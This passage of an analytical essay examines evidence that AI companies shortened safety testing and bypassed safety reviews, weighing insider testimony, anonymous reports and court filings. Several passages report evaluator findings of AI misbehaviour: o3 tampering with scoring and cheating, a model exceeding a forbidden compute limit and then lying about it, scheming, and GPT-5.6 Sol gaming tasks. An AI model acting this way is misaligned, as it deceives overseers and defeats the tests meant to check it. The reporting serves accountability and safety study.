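Coxon's comments on motive are more useful. In the thread that Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* reproduced in Turkish, he wrote that many people at OpenAI had not deeply absorbed the risks, whereas people at Anthropic understood them well but thought they had to build the technology themselves because nobody else would act responsibly. He worked at both companies and can report what colleagues told him. His account of Anthropic closely matches RSP 3.0's argument about the least careful developers setting the pace. But Anthropic had published that argument before he joined, and his colleagues may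 have been repeating it, so his report is not independent support for it.

Coxon told Mills that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help to justify pushing ahead. The published argument leaves this out. If Anthropic's staff exaggerated how dangerous their rivals were, they were sincerely motivated by pressure from rivals but partly mistaken about it. The belief might also have been convenient for people who wanted to win anyway. Coxon's words are compatible with both explanations.

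People at Anthropic mostly did not dispute Coxon's account. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science work, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Amodei said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that the company had recently said it was taking steps to put safety ahead of speed when the two conflicted. Hubinger's reply is an admission against his employer's interest and good evidence about the danger, but it does not show why Anthropic changed any rule. Coxon rejects the label "whistleblower" because he revealed no secrets and only said in public what AI researchers say to each other in private.

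### Why so few describe the meeting

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned in February 2026, about two weeks before the company dropped its pause pledge. He wrote in his letter that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*, and Tech Brew (2026) quotes him on "pressures to set aside what matters most". He did not specify why he was leaving, and the timing alone can't show that he had the pledge in mind.

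The same week, the OpenAI researcher Zoë Hitzig resigned over advertising in ChatGPT. OpenAI had promised to label the advertisements and keep them from influencing answers, but she expected the company's economic incentives to gradually weaken those promises. She said this was a prediction.

Researchers have left companies other than OpenAI and Anthropic over safety. Mills mentions earlier resignations, particularly from Google, and Entrepreneur says departing xAI staff have also raised alarms. The same questions about access apply to these former employees.

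None of the statements discussed here describes a meeting at which a company changed a safety policy. Few people attend such meetings, and those who do are usually senior enough to defend the result. Confidentiality agreements may also cover what people said there. Robinson is probably the exception to the first two points, so his silence on the drafting matters.

### Whether a pattern can replace the meeting

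Critics of the companies can reasonably reply that budgets are better evidence of a company's priorities than what people say in meetings, because budgets are harder to misrepresent. Nisbett and Wilson's experiments also suggest that people may not know their own reasons. If a company repeatedly meets its launch dates by leaving tests unfinished, its choices show that the dates mattered more. On this view, Leike didn't need to attend policy meetings to judge the company's priorities, because he had seen what resources his team was given.

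The testing deadlines support this somewhat. GPT-4's testers discovered dangerous abilities two months into their work, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*, which summarises the Financial Times report on shorter tests. If some dangers take two months to find, a company that allows only days for testing accepts the risk of missing them, whatever its leaders told each other.

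The likelihood ratio can show how much such a pattern is worth. Suppose that on five occasions the planned launch date arrives before testers have finished. Leaders under commercial pressure might launch on time with probability 0.8 on each occasion. Leaders who had learned that the remaining tests added little might do so with probability 0.6. One punctual launch then has a ratio of only 0.8 / 0.6, about 1.3, but five in a row give

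$$\left(\frac{0.8}{0.6}\right)^5 \approx 4.2$$

which is stronger than the ratio of 3 from the witness who heard leaders cite a rival's launch date. So a pattern really can be better evidence than a report of a meeting, at least against the learning explanation. (These probabilities are invented too.)

However, multiplying the ratios is valid only if leaders made five separate decisions. If they decided once to rely on automated tests and applied that decision to every launch, the later launches add almost no evidence and the ratio stays near 1.3. Like the launch-date report, a pattern of on-time launches also does little to separate commercial pressure from rival pressure. If leaders under rival pressure launch on time with probability 0.75, five on-time launches give a ratio of only about 1.4. Remarks made in meetings about the competitor's safeguards would help more.

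The argument could also be circular, because the short tests can't be evidence of why OpenAI shortened them. A pattern in something else would help, such as how much computing power safety teams got or whether the company replaced safety staff who left. Leike's complaint is evidence of that kind. A Fortune (2024) article on departing safety researchers named eight other people who had left OpenAI, including the cofounder John Schulman. Their departures would support Leike's account more strongly if it were clear how many of them left for his reasons.

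A fair account must also include cases where companies put safety first, such as OpenAI's pause in August 2026 and Anthropic's later delay in training its next model. People who resign in protest have little reason to list such cases, and they may not be typical of their colleagues. But OpenAI paused after the Hugging Face breach, when carrying on as before would have been hard to defend. That makes its pause weaker evidence against commercial pressure than one that nobody was demanding.

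Documents written at the time can be better evidence of a pattern than people's memories. When METR, an outside organisation, reviewed OpenAI's fine-tuning tests, OpenAI's guidelines limited it to recommendations that the company could carry out within 14 business days. This written deadline is consistent with a company in a hurry, and the evidence for it doesn't come from someone who resigned. But OpenAI had also invited the criticism, and METR sent it 17 recommendations. Similar documents from successive launches would show whether the time allowed was shrinking.

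The two best-placed witnesses also seem to disagree about what a shortage of resources means. Leike's complaint implies that more computing power would have produced more safety. Robinson told Klein that alignment, the problem of making AI systems want what their makers intend, is not held back by a lack of resources or effort, and said "we don't know how". If he is right, a small safety budget could mean that leaders did not know what to spend the money on. I would trust Leike more on what his own team could have done with the computing power in 2024, because he ran it. But the disagreement makes a small budget weaker evidence that safety was a low priority.

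Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI and regrets having helped to spread the idea of iterative deployment, suggested a sharper test, which thezvi quotes. Brundage objects to releasing a model with flaws the company already knows about when this speeds up shipping but not learning. He does not object to learning things from a release that a company could not have learned otherwise. This works as a hoop test for the learning explanation, and outsiders can apply it. The 12 safety reports that Robinson oversaw describe problems that OpenAI knew about at launch. If the same problems recur across these reports, with no sign that the releases taught OpenAI anything new about them, then learning is a poor explanation for releasing the models so quickly.

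## Anonymous reports that safety testing was shortened

Leike and Robinson described OpenAI as rushed, but neither gave a testing schedule that anyone could check. The most specific claims about OpenAI's schedules come from anonymous sources. Three of them told the Washington Post in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o into a week. In April 2025, the Financial Times cited eight people in reporting that testers now got days instead of months.

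Readers cannot question anonymous sources, so it matters a lot whether their claims are verifiable, meaning that a record or another witness could show whether they are true. "Testers had one week" is verifiable because OpenAI knows when each tester first got access to the model and when the results were due. "This is reckless" is a judgement that no record could prove or disprove. A verifiable claim can still lack corroboration, which is support from an independent source, if the people who hold the records keep them private.

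### A week for GPT-4o

GPT-4o, released in May 2024, was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its new Preparedness Framework. According to the three sources in the Post's story, which the Sun Journal reprinted in full, some members of the safety team felt pressured to speed through the tests to meet a launch date that the company's leaders had set. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began, and testers fitted the work into a single week despite employees' complaints. "We basically failed at the process," one of the sources said.

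People at OpenAI confirmed most of this. A representative of the team that ran the tests, also anonymous, said that the evaluations were done in one week and that the timing had been "squeezed". He thought a week was enough but called it "just not the best way to do it". Spokesperson Lindsey Held said that the company "didn't cut corners", though the launch had been stressful, and that it would allow more time in future. She added that OpenAI had at first held back some of the model's multimedia features to continue its safety work.

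People with opposite interests therefore agree that the testing took a week, though they dispute whether that was enough. An anonymous report is rarely corroborated better than this.

The representative also described preparations that change how the party should be interpreted. In April he had realised that time would be tight, and he agreed on a fallback plan with company leaders, including Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. If the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team also rehearsed and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars.

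Because it had a fallback, OpenAI could plan a party without having decided to launch an unsafe model. The invitations show that leaders had fixed the date, but not that they would have ignored a bad result. But the fallback would work only if somebody recognised a bad result in time, and the representative had warned the Safety Advisory Group, the safety leaders who review the results, that it would have limited time to analyse them.

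In September 2024, sources told The Wall Street Journal that an analysis after GPT-4o's launch had found that the model exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion. They said that staff had nine days for the tests and that executives wanted to launch before Google's annual developer conference. Fortune (2024) also reported nine days, citing sources familiar with the situation, who may have been the same people. The difference between a week and nine days is small, and the sources may have counted from different starting points.

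OpenAI's safety report on GPT-4o partly supports the persuasion claim made by the Journal's sources. The report, published almost three months after the launch, rated the model a "medium" risk for persuasion. OpenAI's framework at the time allowed it to release a model with that rating, so the report does not show that the company broke its own rule. The damaging part of the sources' account is that OpenAI learned of this result only after people were using the model, and confirming that would require dated internal records. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its tracked risks about seven months after the Journal's story. The timing invites suspicion but does not show that one event led to the other.

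The Post's sources did not explain why OpenAI's leaders had chosen that date. William Saunders, a former OpenAI research engineer, had described "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet a shipping date. He spoke on a podcast under his own name, but he resigned in February 2024, before the GPT-4o tests, so his remark can at most suggest an earlier pattern.

### Days for o3

The Financial Times published its story on 11 April 2025, days before OpenAI released o3, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary on Investing.com, staff and outside groups had recently been given just days to run their evaluations. The sources said testers had spent six months on GPT-4. They also said testing had become less thorough, with fewer resources and less time for finding and reducing risks.

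The Financial Times had supported that comparison two years earlier. Financial Times (2023) described a "red team", a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses, which probed GPT-4 over six months. One member, the chemical engineer Andrew White, said on the record that he had used the model to suggest a compound that could act as a chemical weapon, and that with extra tools it had found a place to make it. The six-month figure is therefore well supported, but it is less clear whether it is a fair basis for comparison, since an open-ended search by outside experts is a different exercise from a fixed set of evaluations.

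The sources said that OpenAI wanted to keep up with competitors such as Meta, Google and xAI. Windows Central quotes someone who was testing o3 and cited demand: "because there is more demand for it, they want it out faster." Both are commercial reasons for haste. Neither remark includes the argument that a less careful developer would otherwise set the pace, which would point to rival pressure, but testers may not have heard that argument.

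OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient, and that the models had been tested and mitigated for catastrophic risks. Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that OpenAI called the intermediate versions it had tested "near final". The company also said that there was no standard recipe for fine-tuning, and that it followed best practice and documented what it did.

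A week later a spokesperson told Obsolete that OpenAI's safety practices "continue to be really rigorous" and suggested that descriptions of reduced testing were not "very fair". The spokesperson pointed to the updated Preparedness Framework, which covers the kinds of tests OpenAI runs but sets no minimum number of days for testing.

OpenAI gave no figure of its own in the replies these outlets published. If testers had been given two months, saying so would have been the quickest way to end the story. Companies sometimes withhold internal details whatever the truth, so the omission proves little, but it makes the sources' account of the schedule somewhat more believable.

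Automation can explain why a test took less time, but it is a poor explanation for tests that OpenAI did not report at all. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had run its specialised misuse tests, which use custom data and fine-tuning, only on older and less capable models. The Decoder noted that the safety report for o3-mini mentions a fine-tuned GPT-4o solving one biological task but gives no such result for newer models.

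### How one story became many

Circular reporting occurs when several reports seem to confirm one another but all go back to the same source. Coverage of the Financial Times story shows how easily this happens. Investing.com, The Decoder, Windows Central and City AM each retold it, as did ChainCatcher's *British media* (2025) and Outsource Accelerator's *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*. TechBriefly retold it twice, first in *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025) and again two days later. The testers cited in these eight articles from seven outlets all appear to be the Financial Times's sources.

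A reader who started at even odds and treated each of the eight articles as independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 would reach odds of 6,561 to 1. The articles all rely on one investigation, and counting it once gives odds of 3 to 1.

Retellings can also make the sources seem closer to the events than they were. Investing.com and ChainCatcher describe eight people familiar with the matter or with the testing process. TechBriefly describes all eight as OpenAI staff or outside testers who had themselves been given "just days". Windows Central and City AM both quote a current tester calling the haste reckless, but the words around "reckless" differ. City AM also quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, on the lack of any law requiring companies to tell the public what their models can do. He left OpenAI in 2024, so he could not have watched the o3 tests.

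Windows Central wrote that the Financial Times report "seemingly corroborates" Leike's complaint about shiny products. The report gives his general picture some support, because it describes a later year and a different team's work. But Leike talked about priorities and computing power, while the eight sources talked about testing time, so the report doesn't confirm anything he saw.

Of the follow-up pieces, only Obsolete's adds new evidence. Its reporter went back to OpenAI and obtained a new statement, though it comes from the company itself.

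Other outlets also repeated the Post's story. The line about the party appeared in Futurism, in The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*, and in Windows Central's article on the Financial Times report. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI. Their complaint alleges that the company compressed months of planned safety evaluation into a week, and it quotes the Post's anonymous source on the party.

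A complaint sets out what the plaintiffs hope to prove, and their lawyers may draw on newspaper reports to write it. A journalist who cites "court documents" for the one-week claim is therefore citing the Post again, unless the case has produced something the Post never had, such as the testing calendar or an email about the launch date. Each side in a lawsuit can demand documents from the other, so a press report that enters a case as hearsay can lead to new evidence.

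It is harder to tell how many independent sources the Financial Times story has. Eight people who each had a few days with a model are eight witnesses to short schedules, or fewer if some of them worked on the same team. There may be only one independent source for why the schedules were short, because colleagues share explanations, and a whole office can come to believe "we have to keep up with Google" with or without a meeting about it.

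### What outside testers recorded

The best independent evidence on o3 appeared in the same month. OpenAI reported in its system card for o3 and o4-mini that METR's work on the two models "spanned 15 days". METR had worked on earlier checkpoints, and OpenAI had shared some internal results to help it interpret its findings. The figure does not rest on the Financial Times's sources, some of whom might have worked for METR or similar groups. Fifteen days is longer than "just days" suggests, but about a twelfth of the time GPT-4's red team had.

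METR said in its report on o3 that it had tested the model in a relatively short time with simple tools, and that more effort would probably have drawn out better performance. OpenAI's section on outside assessors doesn't state how many days any other assessor had. According to that section, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that o3 and o4-mini schemed less often than an earlier model but still sometimes misled their users. In one test, a model raised a computing limit it had been told not to change, and when asked about it claimed to have stayed within the limit.

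A short test can find serious problems. In 15 days, METR caught o3 cheating in roughly 1% of all its attempts, and in one environment the model successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs. But according to OpenAI's summary, METR also warned that it might not have been able to detect a model deliberately hiding its abilities, and that testing a finished model allows only limited assurances. The Decoder reported the same concern about conventional test setups.

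METR's complaint was therefore as much about access as about time, and its access has varied. AI Lab Watch wrote in 2024 that METR had tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 before release in the first half of 2023 and seemed to have had no special access since. Having 15 days with o3 was an improvement on that. For GPT-5, in August 2025, METR could have the model's reasoning reviewed and had OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) called this a big step forward. According to OpenAI's account of its external testing, the company also supplied early checkpoints of GPT-5 and versions with fewer safeguards.

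Records from 2026 show that testers had more access, but they rarely include how long testing lasted. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists an April test of GPT-5.5 on "a representative final checkpoint", which addresses the earlier complaint about testing unfinished versions. In June, METR (2026) tested the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and read its raw reasoning. METR listed in detail what OpenAI had provided but did not mention how many days it had for testing.

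More days of testing might not have helped much. METR was trying to estimate the length of task that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The model cheated so often that the estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR did not consider any of its figures robust. It also concluded that no traditional test before release can establish whether models are learning to evade monitoring, because that requires deep access to a company's internal systems.

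OpenAI has since begun to allow that kind of access. In November 2026 it signed agreements for Apollo, METR and two other organisations to work inside the company. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reports that Apollo's team of six will be there for four months. thezvi welcomed the plan but thought it fell short of Altman's earlier pledge of employee-level access. Four months is closer to the six months of testing for GPT-4 than to the 15 days for o3, but the comparison is loose because Apollo will be studying training and internal use rather than deciding whether one model is ready to ship.

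OpenAI's own disclosures, not just anonymous sources, show that it released GPT-5.5 with a test result it had not yet explained. In its tests, the model pretended to be human and gave overconfident answers more often than before. OpenAI suspected false positives and planned to investigate. In *GPT 5.5*, his review of the safety report, thezvi objected that a company without time to investigate has to assume the worst until it does.

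### Why testing might get shorter

If OpenAI did cut its testing time, commercial pressure is an obvious explanation, but several others would also produce a shorter test.

| Explanation | What would support it | GPT-4o and o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Automation | New methods find in days what old ones found in months | OpenAI says this about o3; the Financial Times's sources say that testing became less thorough |
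| A small step from the last model | Short tests for minor updates, long ones for big advances | Testers expected GPT-4o to pass; o3 did better than METR had projected |
| A launch date fixed first | Testers get the time that is left, however much they need | Both sides in the Post's story describe this for GPT-4o |
| Testing moved earlier | Long work on unfinished versions, then a short final check | METR worked on earlier checkpoints of o3 |

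OpenAI could test the automation claim by running today's automated tests on the original GPT-4. If they found within days the dangerous abilities that its testers had needed two months to discover, the shorter schedule would have sacrificed little. If they missed them, the company would have been trading thoroughness for speed, whether or not anyone intended to. How OpenAI used the saved time would also matter, since a company that wanted efficiency for safety's sake might spend the extra weeks on more tests instead of launching sooner.

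The small-step explanation fits GPT-4o better than o3. METR found that o3 was more capable than any other public model and exceeded METR's projections from past trends. OpenAI's leaders may still have expected a small step when the company set the testing schedule. A forecast of o3's abilities made before the tests would help show whether they did.

Unlike the other explanations, a fixed launch date explains how the testing got squeezed but not why anyone chose that date. Leaders might pick a date to upstage Google, to meet a customer contract, or because a large launch takes weeks to organise. OpenAI announced GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's conference opened, which supports the account the Journal's sources gave of that launch. A record of the date OpenAI had planned before Google's schedule was public would be better evidence, because logistics would not easily explain moving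 the launch earlier afterwards.

It would also help to know whether OpenAI postponed launches when tests ran late, since if it did, the launch dates were flexible. In November 2026 OpenAI wrote that its new safety requirements slow its releases, and it named GPT-6.1 Astra as a model it had held back because it needed more time to meet its standards. This shows that the company could delay a release in 2026, after the Hugging Face breach, but it is weak evidence of what its leaders would have done in the spring of 2024.

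Testing might also have moved earlier rather than shrunk. In January 2025 METR argued that safety policies relied too heavily on tests just before release, because a model can be dangerous while a company is still using it internally. A developer that took this advice might test throughout training and leave little for the last week. Anonymous testers who joined only for that week would then truthfully report a short test, but their account would be misleading about the total. A dated list of every evaluation OpenAI ran on o3 would show whether testing was shortened or moved earlier, but the published safety report mostly gives results without dates.

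### Sources that readers cannot question

Reporters know who their anonymous sources are and can press them, while readers see only the published answers. The Post's reporters said their sources were anonymous because they feared retaliation. They also reported that staff expected GPT-4o to pass, which weakened the sources' case. Readers can reasonably give a story more credit for details like these. But reporters also tend to choose the sharpest quotations, so they are less likely to quote a tester who thought ten days was plenty.

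If an o3 tester were named, they could be asked when the model arrived, which planned tests never ran, and what reason OpenAI gave, and the answers might settle most of the argument about the schedule. Knowing the tester's name would help much less in establishing motive, since testers seldom see who set the deadline or why.

Readers could apply a rule from Apollo's agreement with OpenAI to these reports. Apollo may not publish information from its conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, and if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. The one-week testing period for GPT-4o would meet this standard because an OpenAI representative confirmed it. The shortened schedule for o3 would meet it in part because of METR's 15 days. The claim that OpenAI hurried o3 to keep up with its rivals would not meet it yet. The claim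 is plausible, and people who worked to the deadline believe it, but none of them is on record as having seen the decision being made.

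## Sworn testimony and court filings about OpenAI

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made some insiders give their accounts in front of the company's lawyers, which the testers who told the Financial Times that OpenAI was hurrying o3 never had to do. Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015, left its board in 2018 and now owns a competitor, xAI. His suit, filed in 2024, claimed that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had betrayed the company's founding purpose as a charity and enriched themselves. A year before the trial, twelve former employees tried to tell the judge what they knew, but she declined to hear them.

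### The brief that the judge refused

On 11 April 2025 the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig asked the court to accept an amicus brief from twelve former OpenAI employees. An amicus brief lets people who are not parties to a case put an argument to the judge. OpenAI was planning to restructure, and its leaders wanted to give investors control, according to Reuters' *Group of ex-OpenAI employees back Musk's lawsuit to halt OpenAI restructure* (2025). The former employees argued that OpenAI would "fundamentally violate its mission" if the nonprofit gave up control of the business, as quoted in Firstpost's *Ex-OpenAI staffers side with Elon Musk over firm's for-profit transition, file lawsuit*. They also thought the change would make it harder to develop AI safely, according to The Decoder.

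They argue that control of OpenAI affects safety. In its charter, OpenAI promises to put safety research first and to avoid a race that could lead to cutting corners. A nonprofit board, unlike investors, has a duty to the mission and can hold the business to that promise. OpenAI replied that its nonprofit "isn't going anywhere" and that its business would become a public benefit corporation, the same structure as Anthropic.

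The sharpest claims about motive came in a three-page declaration by Todor Markov, one of the twelve. He wrote that Altman had lied to employees about how much he knew of the contracts that OpenAI made departing staff sign, according to *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025). Markov concluded that Altman was probably lying about other things too, and that the charter had been a "smoke screen" to attract idealistic people. Markov could have observed what Altman told the staff, but his claim that the charter was a facade "all along" is an inference about what its writers wanted years earlier. They might have meant it sincerely and found it inconvenient later.

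Markov has conflicting interests. He works for Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI, but he told Goldman that much of his life savings was in OpenAI shares and that he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won.

On 1 May 2025 Judge Gonzalez Rogers (2025) refused the brief in a footnote to *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss*. She wrote that it "contains factual assertions" and did not help her understand the legal issues. OpenAI was then asking her to dismiss claims before trial. A judge deciding such a request assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and asks whether they would add up to a valid legal claim, so further facts don't help. She had accepted an earlier brief from the advocacy group Encode, which argued about the public interest and did not recount events.

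The refusal is therefore not evidence for or against the twelve former employees' allegations. The court did not reject the allegations, and their appearance on its docket does not make them court findings. The former employees would have to appear as witnesses to have their facts considered, and one of them, Rosie Campbell, did so a year later.

### What the courtroom adds

In March 2025 Gonzalez Rogers had also refused to rely on news articles that xAI cited as evidence. She called them "classic hearsay", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. Hearsay is a statement made outside court and offered as proof that it is true. By that standard, what the Financial Times's eight sources said about o3 would not have counted as proof until some of them testified.

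The threat of a perjury charge makes deliberate lies less likely, but witnesses can still misremember. Federal rules of evidence also limit ordinary witnesses mostly to what they saw or heard themselves, and that firsthand knowledge is the first of the five premises an insider's account needs. Lawyers still ask witnesses for opinions, and some of the most widely quoted answers at the trial were opinions.

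Cross-examination also helps, because the other side asks about what the witness would rather leave out. It worked less well than usual at this trial because several important witnesses, including Mira Murati, appeared only in video depositions, which are recorded under oath before a trial. Nobody could ask Murati about what Altman said on the stand a week later.

The trial also brought out documents from the time, including a text exchange from the days in 2023 when OpenAI's board had removed Altman. He asked Murati whether things were "directionally good or bad", and she answered, "Sam this is very bad." The texts are a more exact record than anyone's memory would be, but they do little to explain why the board had acted, and even less to explain why anyone later changed a safety rule.

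Most people know the testimony through news reports, which can introduce mistakes. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Murati said Musk was "creating chaos" among executives. A Reuters story, published by Khaleej Times as *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026), reports that she said this about Altman. The rest of her testimony was about Altman, so Bloomberg probably mixed up the names, but only the transcript could confirm this.

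### Murati and the safety board

Murati was closer to the decisions than any former employee who has spoken publicly. She joined OpenAI in 2018, rose to oversee its engineering, research, product and safety teams, and led its partnership with Microsoft, according to Antena 3's *Dezvăluiri din interiorul OpenAI în procesul lui Elon Musk cu Sam Altman*, which relays a Forbes report in Romanian.

On 6 May 2026, the jury watched the deposition of Mira Murati, OpenAI's former CTO. She said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the deployment safety board, which reviews models before release. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*, reports that she said "no" when a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth. She had checked with the general counsel, Jason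 Kwon. Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath* (2026) quotes her as confirming that "what Jason was saying and what Sam was saying were not the same thing". By her account, she then made sure the board reviewed the model.

Murati took part in both conversations, so she can testify directly that the two accounts differed. Peters (2026) wrote in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words* that Altman lied, but that conclusion also requires inferring that he knew his statement was false. He might have misunderstood Kwon or talked to a different lawyer. A dated message between Altman and Kwon would be the best evidence either way.

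She now runs her own AI company, so she stands to gain from OpenAI's embarrassment. But she testified that she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive in 2023, and that she had pressed the board for a fuller justification for removing him because she feared OpenAI would fall apart. A witness trying to damage him would probably have left that out.

The allegation was already public before Murati testified. *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*, a press report on her deposition, notes that the allegation had featured heavily in a New Yorker investigation. That investigation, *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI* (Farrow and Marantz, 2026), appeared a month earlier. It described about seventy pages of Slack messages, personnel documents and commentary that Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist, compiled for fellow board members in autumn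 2023. The memos accused Altman of deceiving executives and directors about safety procedures.

*Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* reports that Helen Toner, a board member at the time, testified that Murati and Sutskever had supplied the documentation behind the decision to fire Altman. The New Yorker's story, the memos and the testimony could therefore all derive from what Murati told her colleagues. If so, the trial did not add a second witness to the conversation with Altman, though Murati's account carries some more weight because she repeated it at the risk of prosecution. Kwon could be the second witness.

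The day after the jury saw Murati's deposition, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, questioned David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance whom Musk's side paid $1,500 an hour. Piedmont Exedra reports that Molo's question assumed that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that none was needed. Schizer said that a board could not accept such conduct. He was answering a hypothetical question and took its facts as given, so his answer is not evidence that OpenAI skipped the review. If GPT-4 Turbo was the model Murati meant, her testimony contradicts the claim that it was released without one.

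Murati's account is weak evidence about motive, even for a reader who believes all of it. Suppose, again using invented probabilities, that a leader in a hurry to launch would make a false claim like this with probability 0.3, and that a leader who thought the new model too similar to the last one to need a review would do so with probability 0.2. The likelihood ratio is 0.3 / 0.2 = 1.5, which moves even odds only to 3 to 2. Murati's oath gives readers more reason to believe that Altman made the claim, but even certainty that he did would not move the odds past 3 to 2.

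### GPT-4 in India

The other safety board episode came up in court more than three years after it happened. In late 2022 Microsoft was testing a chatbot in its Bing search engine on users in India. Fortune (2023) dated a complaint from one of those users to 23 November 2022, months before the chatbot became notorious for telling a New York Times columnist that it loved him. Microsoft told Semafor in February 2023 that it had been testing a chat feature in India since late 2020, "based on earlier models".

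In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo raised a related concern in the New York Times, saying that some OpenAI staff thought Microsoft had put a new version of GPT-4 into Bing before testing it properly. Microsoft denied this. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that this was his only specific complaint in the article, and suggested that the contracts OpenAI's staff had signed might explain why the charges seemed so lacking in detail.

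The next version came from Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter who wrote a book about OpenAI. According to a summary of an excerpt, *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without approval from the safety committee that it ran jointly with OpenAI, and Altman did not tell OpenAI's board. The excerpt also described a separate incident in the winter of 2022, when Altman told the board that the committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" additions to GPT-4, and Toner later learned that it had approved only one.

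Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarizes details that The New Yorker's investigation later added. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test, and Microsoft went ahead without clearance. Tasha McCauley, another board member, heard about it informally after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, said the incident was "kind of completely ignored". Campbell testified about the same deployment at the trial in May 2026, and TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* called it one of the red flags that led the board to fire Altman.

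Some details of the two episodes have held up better than others.

| Detail | Earlier version | Later evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft used GPT-4 in India | Microsoft denied it in 2024 | Microsoft confirmed it | Held up, and Microsoft withdrew its denial |
| The test started without the safety board's approval | Employees believed that testing had been inadequate | The New Yorker's reporting and Campbell's testimony | Held up and became more specific |
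| Altman kept the test from OpenAI's directors | Hagey's book: he failed to tell them | The New Yorker: he did not mention it at a meeting | His silence held up, but the reason for it is unclear |
| Altman told Murati that lawyers had exempted a model | The New Yorker, April 2026 | Murati's sworn account | Held up on her word |
| OpenAI released that model without a review | A premise in Molo's question | Murati says that she made sure of a review | Contradicted |

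Microsoft's reversal is the strongest evidence in the table, because a company has little reason to confirm an embarrassing test that never happened. Madhyamam, a secondhand source, reports that Microsoft confirmed the test after the New Yorker's article. The reversal may have come earlier, but that would only mean the denial stood for less time.

The insiders who spoke about the India test are less independent than they look. Kokotajlo, Hilton and Campbell were among the twelve people who signed the amicus brief, and they may have discussed their accounts with each other. There is also no sign that they attended the discussions at Microsoft where people decided to go ahead with the test. McCauley did not sign the brief, but she heard about the test secondhand.

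According to Madhyamam's summary, OpenAI advised against the test, but its leadership did not know about the deployment at the time. Both could be true if staff below the leadership gave the advice. But if Altman did not yet know about the test, he could not have been hiding it at that board meeting. Knowing when he learned of it would help most in judging his motive, but none of these accounts includes that date.

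Microsoft decided to deploy, whatever Altman knew. The episode may show that a partner with a product to launch treated the safety review as optional, but it is poor evidence of why OpenAI would later loosen one of its own policies.

### The safety teams and the board

Campbell's testimony on safety staffing is easier to corroborate. She worked on the AGI Readiness team, which studied the risks of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people at most work) and how to reduce them. Piedmont Exedra reports that she said OpenAI had become less focused on research and more focused on commercial products. At the end of 2024, she said, OpenAI told her it was dissolving both her team and the Superalignment team. The company offered people a chance to find other jobs there, but she saw none that would let her do the work she wanted, so she left.

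Miles Brundage, who led the AGI Readiness team, announced its closure in October 2024, and Fortune reported then that OpenAI was moving its staff to other teams. The closure is not in doubt, because Brundage announced it 18 months before the trial and has no part in Musk's case. Campbell's date for the Superalignment team's closure is less certain. Leike, who ran that team with Sutskever, had left in May 2024, and either Campbell or the court reporter may have confused the two closures.

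She conceded two points to OpenAI's lawyers. She agreed that making commercial AI products took a great deal of computing power, which OpenAI got through its deals with Microsoft, though she said this was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". She also accepted that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's. The second point weakened Musk's claim to be a champion of safety, but it has little bearing on OpenAI's motives, since a company can be more careful than a rival and still compromise on safety for money.

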